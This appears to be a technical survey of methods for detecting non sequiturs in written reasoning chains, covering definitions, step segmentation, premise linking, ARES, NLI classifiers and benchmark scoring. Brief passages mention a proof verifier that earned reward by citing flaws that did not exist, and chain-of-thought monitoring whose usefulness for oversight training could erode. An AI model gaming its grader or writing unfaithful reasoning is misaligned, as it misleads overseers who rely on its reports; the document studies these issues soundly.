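# Automated detection of non sequiturs in natural-language reasoning chains

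## What a non sequitur is and what a detector has to decide

A non sequitur (Latin for "it does not follow") is a step in an argument whose conclusion does not follow from the premises offered for it. Finding such steps with software is hard in ordinary prose because writers leave things out, say the same thing in different words and rarely mark which earlier sentence a conclusion rests on. Much of the prose to be checked now comes from language models, which do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, before the answer. Tools for checking a chain-of-thought include classifiers that compare pairs of sentences, programs that translate sentences into formal logic, models that score the steps of mathematical solutions, and general language models instructed to look for mistakes.

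A small chain shows most of the difficulties:

1. The museum is closed on Mondays.
2. Today is Monday.
3. So the museum is closed today.
4. So the café next door is closed.
5. So Ana cannot have lunch there today.

Lines 1 and 2 are context, and lines 3 to 5 are conclusions. Line 3 follows, but line 4 does not follow as written, because many cafés stay open when the building next door closes. Line 5 follows well enough from line 4, but line 4 is unsupported.

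### Valid, grounded and sound steps

A reasoning chain is a sequence of written steps leading from a question and its context to an answer. A step is one conclusion together with the premises behind it. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, write the premises as p1, ..., pn and the conclusion as c, and call the step valid when

p1, ..., pn ⊢ c

The sign ⊢ means "proves", so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The premises themselves may be false. In step 3 of the museum chain, p1 is line 1, p2 is line 2 and c is line 3.

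A premise is grounded if it appears in the context or among earlier conclusions. Otherwise, the writer has invented it. A step is sound if it is valid and all its premises are grounded. Step 5 is sound (granting that a closed café serves no lunch) because its premise, line 4, is an earlier conclusion, and the definition doesn't require earlier conclusions to come from sound steps. So step 4 is the only unsound step in the museum chain, but it is enough to make the whole chain unsound.

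Logicians use "sound" differently, to mean that an argument is valid and its premises are true (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Validity and Soundness*). If the museum's website gives the wrong closing day, step 3 is still valid and grounded, but a logician would call it unsound. A checker that has only the text can test whether a step is grounded, but not whether its premises are true. From here on, this report uses "sound" to mean valid and grounded unless it specifies the logicians' sense.

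Knowing whether a conclusion is true does not settle whether the argument for it is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false. Another of its examples is that all popes reside at the Vatican, that John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and that John Paul II is therefore a pope. Every line was true when John Paul II was alive, but the argument is invalid because the Vatican has other residents. The same applies to the museum chain. If the café is shut for repairs, line 4 is true, but step 4 is still invalid. If the museum opens this one Monday for a holiday, line 3 is false, but step 3 is still valid.

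A chain that combines the two kinds of fault can reach the right answer with no sound step in it. Sadeddine and Suchanek illustrate this with a puzzle about whether a video game sold a million units. The context states that every game on a certain list was acclaimed by critics or sold a million units, and that "Legend of Zelda" is on the list and was not acclaimed. It follows by elimination that the game sold a million units. The faulty chain instead concludes from the game's place on the list that critics acclaimed it, which is invalid and contradicts the context. It then adds a premise that is not in the context, that acclaimed games sell a million units, and arrives at the correct answer, "yes".

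A checker for ordinary prose has to take account of what words mean as well as logical form. For example, it has to accept "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married", even though this argument has the form "x is F, therefore x is not G", which is not valid in general. Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, and some logicians reply to this example that the argument contains an implicit premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. The checker has to accept the argument whether or not they are right.

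### Strict and broad senses

In the strict sense, a non sequitur is any step that is not deductively valid. The broad sense is closer to how people use the term when they object to an argument. LibreTexts' *Non Sequitur*, a page from a textbook by Bradley Dowden, applies it to a conclusion supported only by weak or irrelevant reasons, such as the advice not to buy a television today because it is Tuesday and Tuesdays are boring. Dowden distinguishes this from giving no argument at all. Someone who keeps telling Rafael that he really ought to vote for the Democrat has given no reason for that conclusion to follow from.

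The strict and broad senses differ on many steps. Suppose the chain had better evidence about the café: its lights are off, its door is locked and the chairs are on the tables. Most people would conclude that it is closed. In the strict sense, this is a non sequitur, because all three could be true of an open café.

People rely on steps like that in everyday life, science and law. Some are inductive, from observed cases to unobserved ones. Some are abductive, from evidence to whatever would best explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that abduction is frequent in both everyday and scientific reasoning. Others are defeasible, which the encyclopedia's entry *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. In its legal example, H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a claim to have a contract can fail in exceptional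 circumstances even when the standard definition of a contract is met. Its scientific example is a law of nature that holds only when other things are equal.

According to the entry, writing all the exceptions into the premises would not save the strict sense, because every law would become impossibly long and because there are exceptions that nobody has met yet or can imagine. John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls the old view that good reasoning has to be deductively valid "thoroughly discredited". A strict detector run on a medical case note would flag most of it, and those flags would be correct under the strict definition but useless to a doctor.

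The broad sense has drawbacks too, because an added premise can defeat a defeasible argument, though it never makes a valid deduction invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, as when a customer walks out of the dark café holding a fresh coffee. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and conclusion, as when the café keeps its front room dark and locked all winter and serves at the back. A detector that uses the broad sense therefore has to check the rest of the context as well as the step's premises, because a defeater may appear elsewhere.

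People also disagree about how much support is enough. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, note that annotators struggle to place their threshold between strict deduction and fallible common sense. They drew up more than 30 conditions to guide the scoring, and their annotators' raw agreement was 79%, against 70% and 61% for two earlier datasets with looser instructions. Sadeddine and Suchanek, who asked only about strict validity and grounding, had 98.6% agreement. (Their material was also simpler, so the definition can't take all the credit.)

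A workable definition for natural language falls between the two senses. A step is a non sequitur if its conclusion does not follow from its premises even after a fair reader has added acceptable unstated premises. Step 5 needs the premise "a closed café serves no lunch", which nobody will object to. Step 4 needs "the café keeps the museum's hours", which the chain gives no reason to believe. How strictly a conclusion must follow depends on the subject, since a logic puzzle requires proof and a diagnosis requires adequate support.

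### Faults that are not non sequiturs

In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found the field's terminology very confused and proposed four criteria for judging a step. Groundedness and validity mean much the same as above. A step is coherent if earlier steps have introduced what it relies on. For example, "next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nobody has explained where the 42 came from. A step has utility if it helps to reach the answer. Variations on the museum chain show how a non sequitur differs from related faults.

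| Line in the chain | Fault | Does a conclusion fail to follow? |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum is closed on Mondays", when it really closes on Tuesdays | Factual error | No. Line 3 still follows |
| "A ticket costs 12 euros, so three tickets cost 34 euros" | Calculation error | Yes, but only through bad arithmetic |
| "The café belongs to the museum and keeps its hours, so it is closed", when the context contains nothing of the kind | Invented premise | No |
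| "The museum has a fine collection of clocks" | Irrelevant but harmless remark | No. The writer infers nothing from it |
| "The museum is closed today, so the café next door is closed" | Non sequitur | Yes |

The row with the calculation error is hard to classify. Strictly, the step is invalid, since the premises entail 36 euros, not 34. But the writer chose the right inference and only miscalculated, and a tool that is good at checking multiplication may not help with the café example. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that "valid" tends to mean that earlier steps entail the new one in factual and commonsense reasoning, but that the step is correct in mathematics. Two tools can therefore both report high accuracy on "validity" after learning to detect different things.

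### The detection task

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal version of the task. It is a test set of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the errors. The detector takes a problem and a solution split into steps s0, ..., s(n−1), and returns the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) builds the same output from smaller judgements. Its verifier takes the problem and the chain up to a given step, and outputs yes or no for whether that step is a valid inference, assuming all earlier steps are correct. The verifier checks each step in order, and the first "no" marks the error. Many tools instead give each step a score, which needs a cut-off. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, the predicted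 error is the first step to score below 0.5.

For the museum chain, the right output is 4, counting by the chain's own line numbers. The output doesn't cover step 5 because it can be debatable whether steps after an error are correct, as Zheng and colleagues explain with an algebra example. If a solution wrongly computes x = 2 where x should be 3, later steps may follow the rules of algebra perfectly while using the wrong number. Annotators would disagree about step 5 in the same way, since it follows from line 4 but also relies on that line's error. Asking only for the first error avoids this disagreement, but it also ignores any new mistake in later steps.

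Collections of labelled solutions differ in what they count as an error. Zheng and colleagues include missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to hard physics questions. They looked for the first false claim and did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its support was incomplete. A non sequitur with a believable conclusion can therefore be an error under the first rule but not the second, so a score on either collection is only indirect evidence about non sequiturs.

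Human experts find the task hard too. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, nearly all because they consulted up to five experts and no three agreed.

### Scoring a detector

A false alarm is a good step that the detector flags, and a miss is a bad step that it does not flag. Take ten chains, four with a bad step and six without. Suppose a detector flags three of the four flawed chains, naming the right step in two of them and the wrong step in the third, and lets the fourth through. It also flags two of the six good chains. Counting by chains, the scores are:

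- Precision, the share of flagged chains that really are flawed: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- Recall, the share of flawed chains that the detector flags: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- Accuracy on flawed chains, which requires naming the right step: 2 of 4, or 0.50.
- Accuracy on good chains, which requires passing them: 4 of 6, or 0.67.
- First-error F1, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies: 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or 0.57.

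The main score on ProcessBench is first-error F1, which differs from the usual F1 that combines precision and recall. A detector that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero on it.

A detector can achieve high recall by flagging almost everything. Of the eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as monitors, the one with the highest recall caught 97% of the flawed solutions, but it flagged 94.5% of all solutions and passed only 8% of the good ones. Scores that ignore where the error occurs also mislead. The same study considered a rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer disagrees with the answer key. This rule never reads the reasoning and cannot identify a bad step, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of good solutions passed) is 0.888, higher than any of the eight monitors achieved without the key.

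A detector's precision depends on how common flawed chains are. Suppose the detector from the ten-chain example has the same error rates on a collection where one chain in twenty is flawed. Its first-error F1 stays at 0.57, but its precision drops from 0.60 to about 0.11, so about nine in ten alarms are false.

Some studies count "valid" as the positive class, so a false positive is a missed non sequitur and a false negative is a false alarm. Sadeddine and Suchanek describe a symbolic checker with very high precision and low recall, meaning that it rarely approves an invalid step but fails to approve many valid ones. As a detector of non sequiturs, it has few misses and many false alarms.

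Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on how the detector's flags are used. Balcan and colleagues argue that misses do more harm when a verifier guides a model as it writes, because the model builds on the bad step after a miss but can try again after a false alarm. When a person has to read every flagged step, false alarms waste that person's time.

### Why anyone wants this

The simplest reason to look for non sequiturs is that checking the final answer does not check the argument. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, all written by open models of 2024, the share containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set. Yeadon and colleagues studied frontier models of 2026 and found errors in 24 of 154 solutions with correct answers, but in only two did the error undermine the argument for the answer. One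 of the two is a clear non sequitur. Asked whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers the violin's resonance frequency, the model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because of the added mass.

So for current models, the harmful cases look rare on questions with a checkable answer. But many tasks, such as proofs, have no final answer to compare with a key. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also points out that when a model uses tools, one wrong intermediate step can do damage downstream even if the final answer is right.

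Step checking also supplies a training signal. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and used the grade as the reward for a model learning to write proofs. That model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. During training, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing flaws that did not exist, so they trained a second model to check whether the cited flaws were real.

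The remaining use is oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose that automated monitors read a model's chain-of-thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far worse than reading its reasoning. A right answer reached by a bad step resembles the cases these monitors are meant to catch, because the output looks fine but the process behind it is flawed. Whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer is a separate question. Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for writing valid steps may make its chain-of-thought a less faithful record of how it reaches its decisions. Training a model against a step checker may therefore make its reasoning tidier but less useful for oversight.

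## Dividing a chain into steps and finding each step's premises

The museum chain had numbered lines, and the solutions in ProcessBench come already cut into steps, but ordinary text has no such marks. Even when a sentence begins with "so", a reader has to work out which earlier sentences it rests on. Before a detector can judge the logic, it has to decide where each step begins and ends and which earlier statements are the step's premises. Mistakes in either task are easy to confuse with faults in the reasoning, because if the detector misses one of a valid step's premises, the step looks like a non sequitur.

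### Where one step ends and the next begins

Most researchers split a chain at its blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), but the evidence for this practice is limited. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports it by citing PRM800K, a large collection of mathematical solutions with a human label on every step, in which line breaks often mark the start of a new subgoal. The paper also notes that few studies have tested ways of segmenting chains.

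Splitting a chain at blank lines can divide one inference between two units. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) shows an example in which a small model puts blank lines around its equations, so that one unit contains only the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the next contains only the equation. The first unit makes no claim, and the second gives no reason for its equation, so a checker can't judge the inference from either unit alone.

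Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions instead use few blank lines and run several inferences together. Suppose one unit of the museum chain read "The museum is closed today, so the café next door is closed, so Ana cannot have lunch there". A checker could flag the unit, but the flag wouldn't show which of the two inferences was at fault. Unit size also affects scores, since identifying the faulty step is easier among three long units than among thirty short ones.

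*TRACES* (2026) found no agreement in the literature on what a step is, and it lists problems with three ways of dividing a chain. Cutting at every sentence can split a step, because a single step in mathematics often takes several sentences. Asking the model that writes the chain to insert a marker between steps adds text and can cause mistakes. Cutting where the model is least certain of its next word often separates equations from each other, and it requires access to the model's internals.

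Another option is to have a language model redo the cuts. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues removed every line break and asked a large Qwen model to put breaks back between logically complete steps. The model altered fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers discarded any whose final answer had changed. *Reasoning Jury* warns that on long chains such a model may cut differently on each run and may rewrite the text. That paper instead cuts only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which would keep "we have:" with its equation.

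Strict instructions reduce the risk that a model will reword the chain while dividing it. For *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a test set of reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) told the segmenting model to copy every step word for word, aim for 5 to 12 steps, and avoid steps shorter than about 80 characters.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether dividing solutions into better steps helps a judge, the model that checks them. They had a model segment solutions into units that each served one purpose, kept only the segmentations that reproduced the original text exactly, and used them to train the solution-writing model to mark its own steps. For their smaller model, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 with no loss of accuracy. Judges trained by reinforcement learning then scored 36.1 on ProcessBench instead of 32.4 under one labelling scheme, and 36.2 instead of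 31.0 under another. The scores of judges trained only to reproduce the labels hardly changed. All of these judges were weak, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others. Xiong and colleagues expect more benefit for models that reason at length, where splitting at blank lines produces over 150 units of about 30 tokens (word fragments) each, but they did not test this.

### Linking each step to its premises

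Irrelevant text makes language models worse at word problems, and most of a long chain is irrelevant to any one step. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) propose checking each step against only its own premises instead of everything before it. They call a chain in which each step is linked to its premises a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC.

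They define the premises P_i of step s_i as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

F(s_i | P_i) = 1

F(s_i | P_i without s_j) = 0, for every s_j in P_i

F is 1 if the given steps are enough to check s_i, and 0 if they are not. So the premises must suffice, and removing any one of them must leave the step uncheckable. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A language model reads the question, the chain so far and the new step, and lists the step's premises.
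2. The model looks at the step alone for mathematical errors.
3. The model sees the step with its premises, and nothing else from the chain, and judges whether the two are logically consistent.
4. A program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels the step an accumulation error.

In the museum chain, line 3 has lines 1 and 2 as its premises and passes the logic check. Line 4 has only line 3 as a premise and fails. Line 5 follows from line 4, so it passes, but it counts as an accumulation error because line 4 is wrong.

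Leaving out a premise does more harm than adding an unnecessary one. If the model left out line 2, that today is Monday, line 3 would look like a non sequitur. Recall therefore matters most, and Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the premises on four sets of mathematics problems. Between 70% and 81% of the premises it named were right. Asking about each pair of steps separately worked worse than asking for all the premises at once. The pairwise method takes many more queries, and the models tended to include premises of premises.

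To test the error checks, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. It contains solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, and correct solutions that GPT-4o altered by inserting an error and adjusting the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview generated the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 4 of its premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

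Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking against premises raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 points on MATH.

| Model | What it saw | Good steps identified | New errors identified | Accumulation errors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole chain so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Whole chain so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
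| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Part of the rise in the last column comes from a difference in procedure. In the whole-chain setting, the model had to recognise accumulation errors itself, whereas PARC works them out from the links. The column for new errors is a fairer test of whether a shorter context helps, and it shows gains of 14 and 7 points. False alarms also increased. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%.

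Inserted errors were also easier to find than natural ones. Given only the premises, GPT-4o scored 87% on GSM8K solutions with inserted errors and 65% on those with natural errors, so tests on inserted errors probably overstate how well a detector works on natural ones.

### Judging each claim on the claims that survive

PARC treats a premise as either right or wrong, but a checker's judgment is often uncertain. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that accounts for this uncertainty, Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES). ARES goes through the chain in order and keeps each claim as a possible premise with a probability equal to the degree of support it gets from the claims already kept.

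The method needs an entailment model E, which takes some premises and a conclusion and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premises support the conclusion. If the context has n claims, the score of the k-th conclusion is

τ_k = Σ_α E(C(α), C_(n+k)) × Pr[α]

Here α is one way of keeping some earlier claims and dropping the rest, C(α) is the set of claims kept, and Pr[α] is the probability of that selection. The score is the average support for the conclusion over every such selection.

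The museum chain gives a three-step example with invented numbers. Assume that lines 1 and 2 are certain.

- Line 3 gets 0.9 from lines 1 and 2, so τ_1 = 0.9.
- Line 4 gets 0.2 if line 3 stays and 0.1 if it goes, so τ_2 = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19.
- Line 5 gets 0.9 if line 4 stays and 0.1 if it goes. Line 4 stays with probability 0.19, so τ_3 = 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.25.

With a cut-off of 0.5, ARES flags lines 4 and 5. A checker that accepted every earlier line as a premise would give line 5 a score of 0.9 and pass it.

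The number of selections doubles with every claim, so ARES estimates the average from random samples. For a ten-step chain, 265 samples per step put every estimate within 0.1 of its true τ with 90% probability. This guarantee, the one in the paper's title, covers only sampling error, so more samples won't correct a score that is wrong because the entailment model misjudged a step.

You et al. compared ARES with several simpler checkers, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. The figures are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for good steps and the F1 for bad steps.

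| Benchmark | ARES | All earlier claims as premises | Context only as premises | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 64.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 64.3% |
| DeltaBench (long chains) | 70.8% | 69.9% | 59.4% | 38.1% |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic logic) | 90.3% | 49.1% | 61.9% | 62.8% |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 63.3% | 42.8% | 58.9% | 53.0% |

ARES averages 72.1%, but ClaimTrees, a dataset that You and colleagues built to include errors that spread, raises that average considerably. On ClaimTrees, ARES stayed at 89% or above for chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, it roughly tied with the best simpler method. You and colleagues attribute this to errors spreading less in naturally occurring chains and to annotators not always marking the spread. ARES also depends on a capable entailment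 model. With the small Qwen3-4B, it scored 49.8% on DeltaBench, below the 57.9% scored by the checker that used only the context.

In one ClaimTrees chain, claim 7 uses a nonexistent rule to derive the symbol SG, and claim 8 then applies a real rule to SG. The checker that accepted all earlier claims as true gave claim 8 a perfect score, while ARES gave it zero. ClaimTrees labels claim 8 as wrong, so ARES's score counts as correct. But claim 8 does follow from claim 7, so a benchmark that tested only whether a claim follows from earlier ones would count ARES's flag as a false alarm.

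### Labelling a step that follows from a mistake

Researchers have not settled on how to label steps that build on an earlier mistake. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) mark such a step as incorrect unless it corrects the mistake or tries something new, a rule they call Error Propagation. Zhao and colleagues similarly mark a step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the chain, and they give it the same error type as the original mistake. They make an exception for steps that only restate what the chain has already concluded. "So far, the museum and the café are both closed" would therefore count as correct, even though one of its two claims is unsupported.

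All the rules below accept line 3 of the museum chain and reject line 4. They differ on line 5.

| Whose rule | Verdict on line 5 |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | No label, because it comes after the first error |
| Balcan and colleagues | Undefined, so the verifier may answer either way |
| Sadeddine and Suchanek | Sound |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Accumulation error |
| You and colleagues | Unsound |
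| Yang and colleagues | Incorrect |
| Zhao and colleagues | Incorrect, with the error type of line 4 |

A detector that flags lines 4 and 5 therefore makes no errors under You and colleagues' rule but raises a false alarm under Sadeddine and Suchanek's. Scores from datasets with different rules are not comparable, even when both papers describe the task as finding unsound steps.

The separate label that Mukherjee and colleagues use seems the most informative for finding non sequiturs. Line 5 needs no repair of its own, since good evidence for line 4 would be enough to support it. But anyone deciding whether Ana can have lunch at the café has no more reason to trust line 5 than line 4. A single "incorrect" label hides this difference, and one early mistake in a long chain can also lead to dozens of steps being labeled "incorrect".

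### The local-checking assumption

Nearly all of these methods assume that a checker can judge a step without reading what comes after it. Balcan and colleagues state this assumption in their theory of learned verifiers, where some verifier in a known class H matches an expert's yes-or-no judgment of every step using only the problem and the preceding steps. Their notion of a local check is broad, since it includes everything written so far, whereas PARC keeps only a few premises. The assumption lets them prove limits on how many mistakes a learner makes before it settles on the right verifier. If H is finite, a learner that is allowed both to accept bad steps and to reject good ones makes at most on the order of log |H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of verifiers in H. For some classes, a learner that must never accept a bad step can be forced to make |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections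 of good steps.

Proof by contradiction is difficult for any checker that treats every line as a claim needing support. For example, the proof that there is no largest whole number begins "Suppose N is the largest whole number", which is false and doesn't follow from anything. The next step is that N + 1 is a larger whole number, which contradicts the supposition, so no largest number exists. ARES would probably drop the opening line for lack of support, and the contradiction would then lose its premise. A verifier that processes the whole text up to each step can use the word "suppose" to identify the supposition. But it also has to identify where the supposition ends, since a later step that still treats N as the largest number would be a real non sequitur.

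A detector that reports only the first error can also point to a mistake that the writer has already withdrawn. Suppose the museum chain continued with a sixth line: "Wait, the café may keep its own hours, so Ana should check." Yang and colleagues would mark this line correct under a second rule, Error Cessation, which accepts a step that fixes an earlier mistake or starts a new approach without error. The detector would still return 4, which is accurate as the location of the first error.

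Existing step-scoring models handle such chains badly. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had mistakes that the writer later corrected. The best model classified 98% of the first set as correct and 88% of the second. The other two fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

Some labelling methods drop the local assumption and use later steps to judge earlier ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it. By that rule, line 6 is evidence against line 4. A checker that must intervene while the chain is still being written can't use this approach. A retraction also doesn't prove that a step was wrong, since a writer can withdraw a correct step.

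Judging abandoned lines of thought also requires reading ahead. A model may try an approach, make an invalid inference, then drop the approach and solve the problem another way. Zhao and colleagues told their annotating models to count a false claim as an error only if a later step relies on it on the way to the answer, or if the final answer contains it. Nobody can apply that test when the claim first appears. Once the chain is complete, premise links make the test easier, because following them backwards from the final answer identifies the steps it depends on. An error in any other step did not contribute to the answer. This works only if the links are complete, since one missing link can make an error that did affect the answer look harmless.

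## Entailment classifiers as step checkers

Once a step's premises are identified, the remaining task is to decide whether its conclusion follows from them. Researchers had tools for a very similar task, natural language inference (NLI), long before language models wrote out their reasoning. An NLI classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. An NLI premise can be several sentences long, so it can hold all the premises of a step. Most non sequiturs should get the neutral label. For example, "the museum is closed" neither establishes nor rules out "the café is closed."

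### What the label "entailment" means

The task dates from Recognising Textual Entailment, a 2005 competition backed by the PASCAL research network. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out its rules in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They wanted one test for a skill that question answering, summarisation and machine translation all need, and they asked only for "true" or "false". Later rounds added contradiction as an answer, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019).

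Under the definition that became standard, repeated in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This differs from deductive validity. One item in the 2005 data describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The PASCAL organisers labelled the pair "true", although they admitted that he could have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994. Annotators could also rely on common knowledge. Guidelines quoted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) let them assume that a country's president is one of its citizens.

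Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, show that readers infer some things a text does not deductively imply and fail to infer some things it does. "Most of the passengers survived" leads readers to infer that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. A set of axioms deductively implies theorems that took mathematicians great effort to prove, and no ordinary reader would infer them. A classifier that reproduced the NLI definition perfectly would therefore pass some invalid steps and flag some valid but difficult ones. Semantic entailment, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls it, falls between what readers would infer and what deductively follows. It covers inferences that hold because of what their words mean, like the earlier one about Juan the bachelor.

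The looseness is partly an advantage for everyday reasoning, because readers fill in acceptable unstated premises without being told to. But the standard definition also counts an inference as entailment if most readers would make it by mistake. Korman and colleagues would replace "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring". This change matters for detecting non sequiturs because the ones most worth catching are those that readers accept. They also show that textual entailment is not transitive, so each step in a chain can follow from the one before even if the last conclusion does not follow from the original text. If each of ten steps is 90% likely to hold given the previous ones, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%.

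### From a step to a verdict

To check a step with an NLI classifier:

1. Rewrite the premises and conclusion so that they make sense alone, replacing words such as "there" with what they refer to.
2. Join the premises into one text.
3. Give the classifier this text as the premise and the step's conclusion as the hypothesis. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Flag the step if the entailment probability is below a threshold θ.

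In symbols, the detector flags a step when

P_entail(p1 + ... + pn ; c) < θ

where + means joining the sentences. For the museum chain, the output might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Line | Premise text | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The museum is closed on Mondays. Today is Monday. | The museum is closed today. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
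| 4 | The museum is closed today. | The café next door to the museum is closed today. | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 5 | The café next door to the museum is closed today. | Ana cannot have lunch at the café today. | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With θ at 0.5, the detector flags only line 4. With θ at 0.9, it also flags line 5, a false alarm caused by the unstated premise that closed cafés serve no lunch. A detector that flagged only contradictions would pass all three lines, since even line 4 has a contradiction probability of 0.03.

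### Entailer, ROSCOE and ReCEval

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, used entailment scores to build arguments. Given a possible answer to a science question, their system writes premises that might support it, then looks for further premises to support those, and so on. The result is an entailment tree, with the answer at the root and basic facts at the leaves. The proof score of a statement N with premises P = p1, ..., pn is

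s_r(N) = s(p1) × ... × s(pn) × s_e(P ⊢ N)

Here s_e is the model's score for whether the premises entail N. The score s(p) of a premise p is the higher of the model's direct estimate that p is true and p's own proof score. A proof with a low entailment score gets a low score even if its premises are true.

EntailmentBank, the main source of Entailer's training data, contained only good entailments, so Entailer also needed bad ones. An early version of the model generated proofs for wrong answers, and crowdworkers judged the premises and the inference separately. One proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs from the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The second premise is false, but the conclusion follows. Examples like this teach a model to separate validity from truth, which people often fail to do because of belief bias, the tendency to accept an inference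 when its conclusion is believable.

Six annotators then read Entailer's one-step proofs of 100 correct answers and judged that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70% of them, compared with 34% for explanations from an earlier system, Macaw. Entailer's own scores had selected these proofs, so the remainder suggests how often its scorer was too lenient. Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the same model answered correctly without a proof. In 10% of these cases, the inference was plainly invalid. One proof concluded that new leaves begin to grow in the fall from the premises that old leaves fall then and that new leaves begin to grow. Another 9% were faulty abductions, such as concluding that cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can heat things.

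Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, turned to checking chains that language models had already written. Two of their 18 metrics use an NLI classifier. One compares every pair of steps in the chain, h_i and h_j, and the other compares every step with every sentence of the context. The first is

self-consistency = 1 − max P_contradiction(h_i, h_j)

Neither metric penalises a neutral step, so line 4 of the museum chain would have almost no effect on either score. Taking the maximum over all pairs also makes long chains look worse. A chain of 30 steps has 435 pairs, and if the classifier wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of them, independently, it would report at least one in about 99% of good chains of this length.

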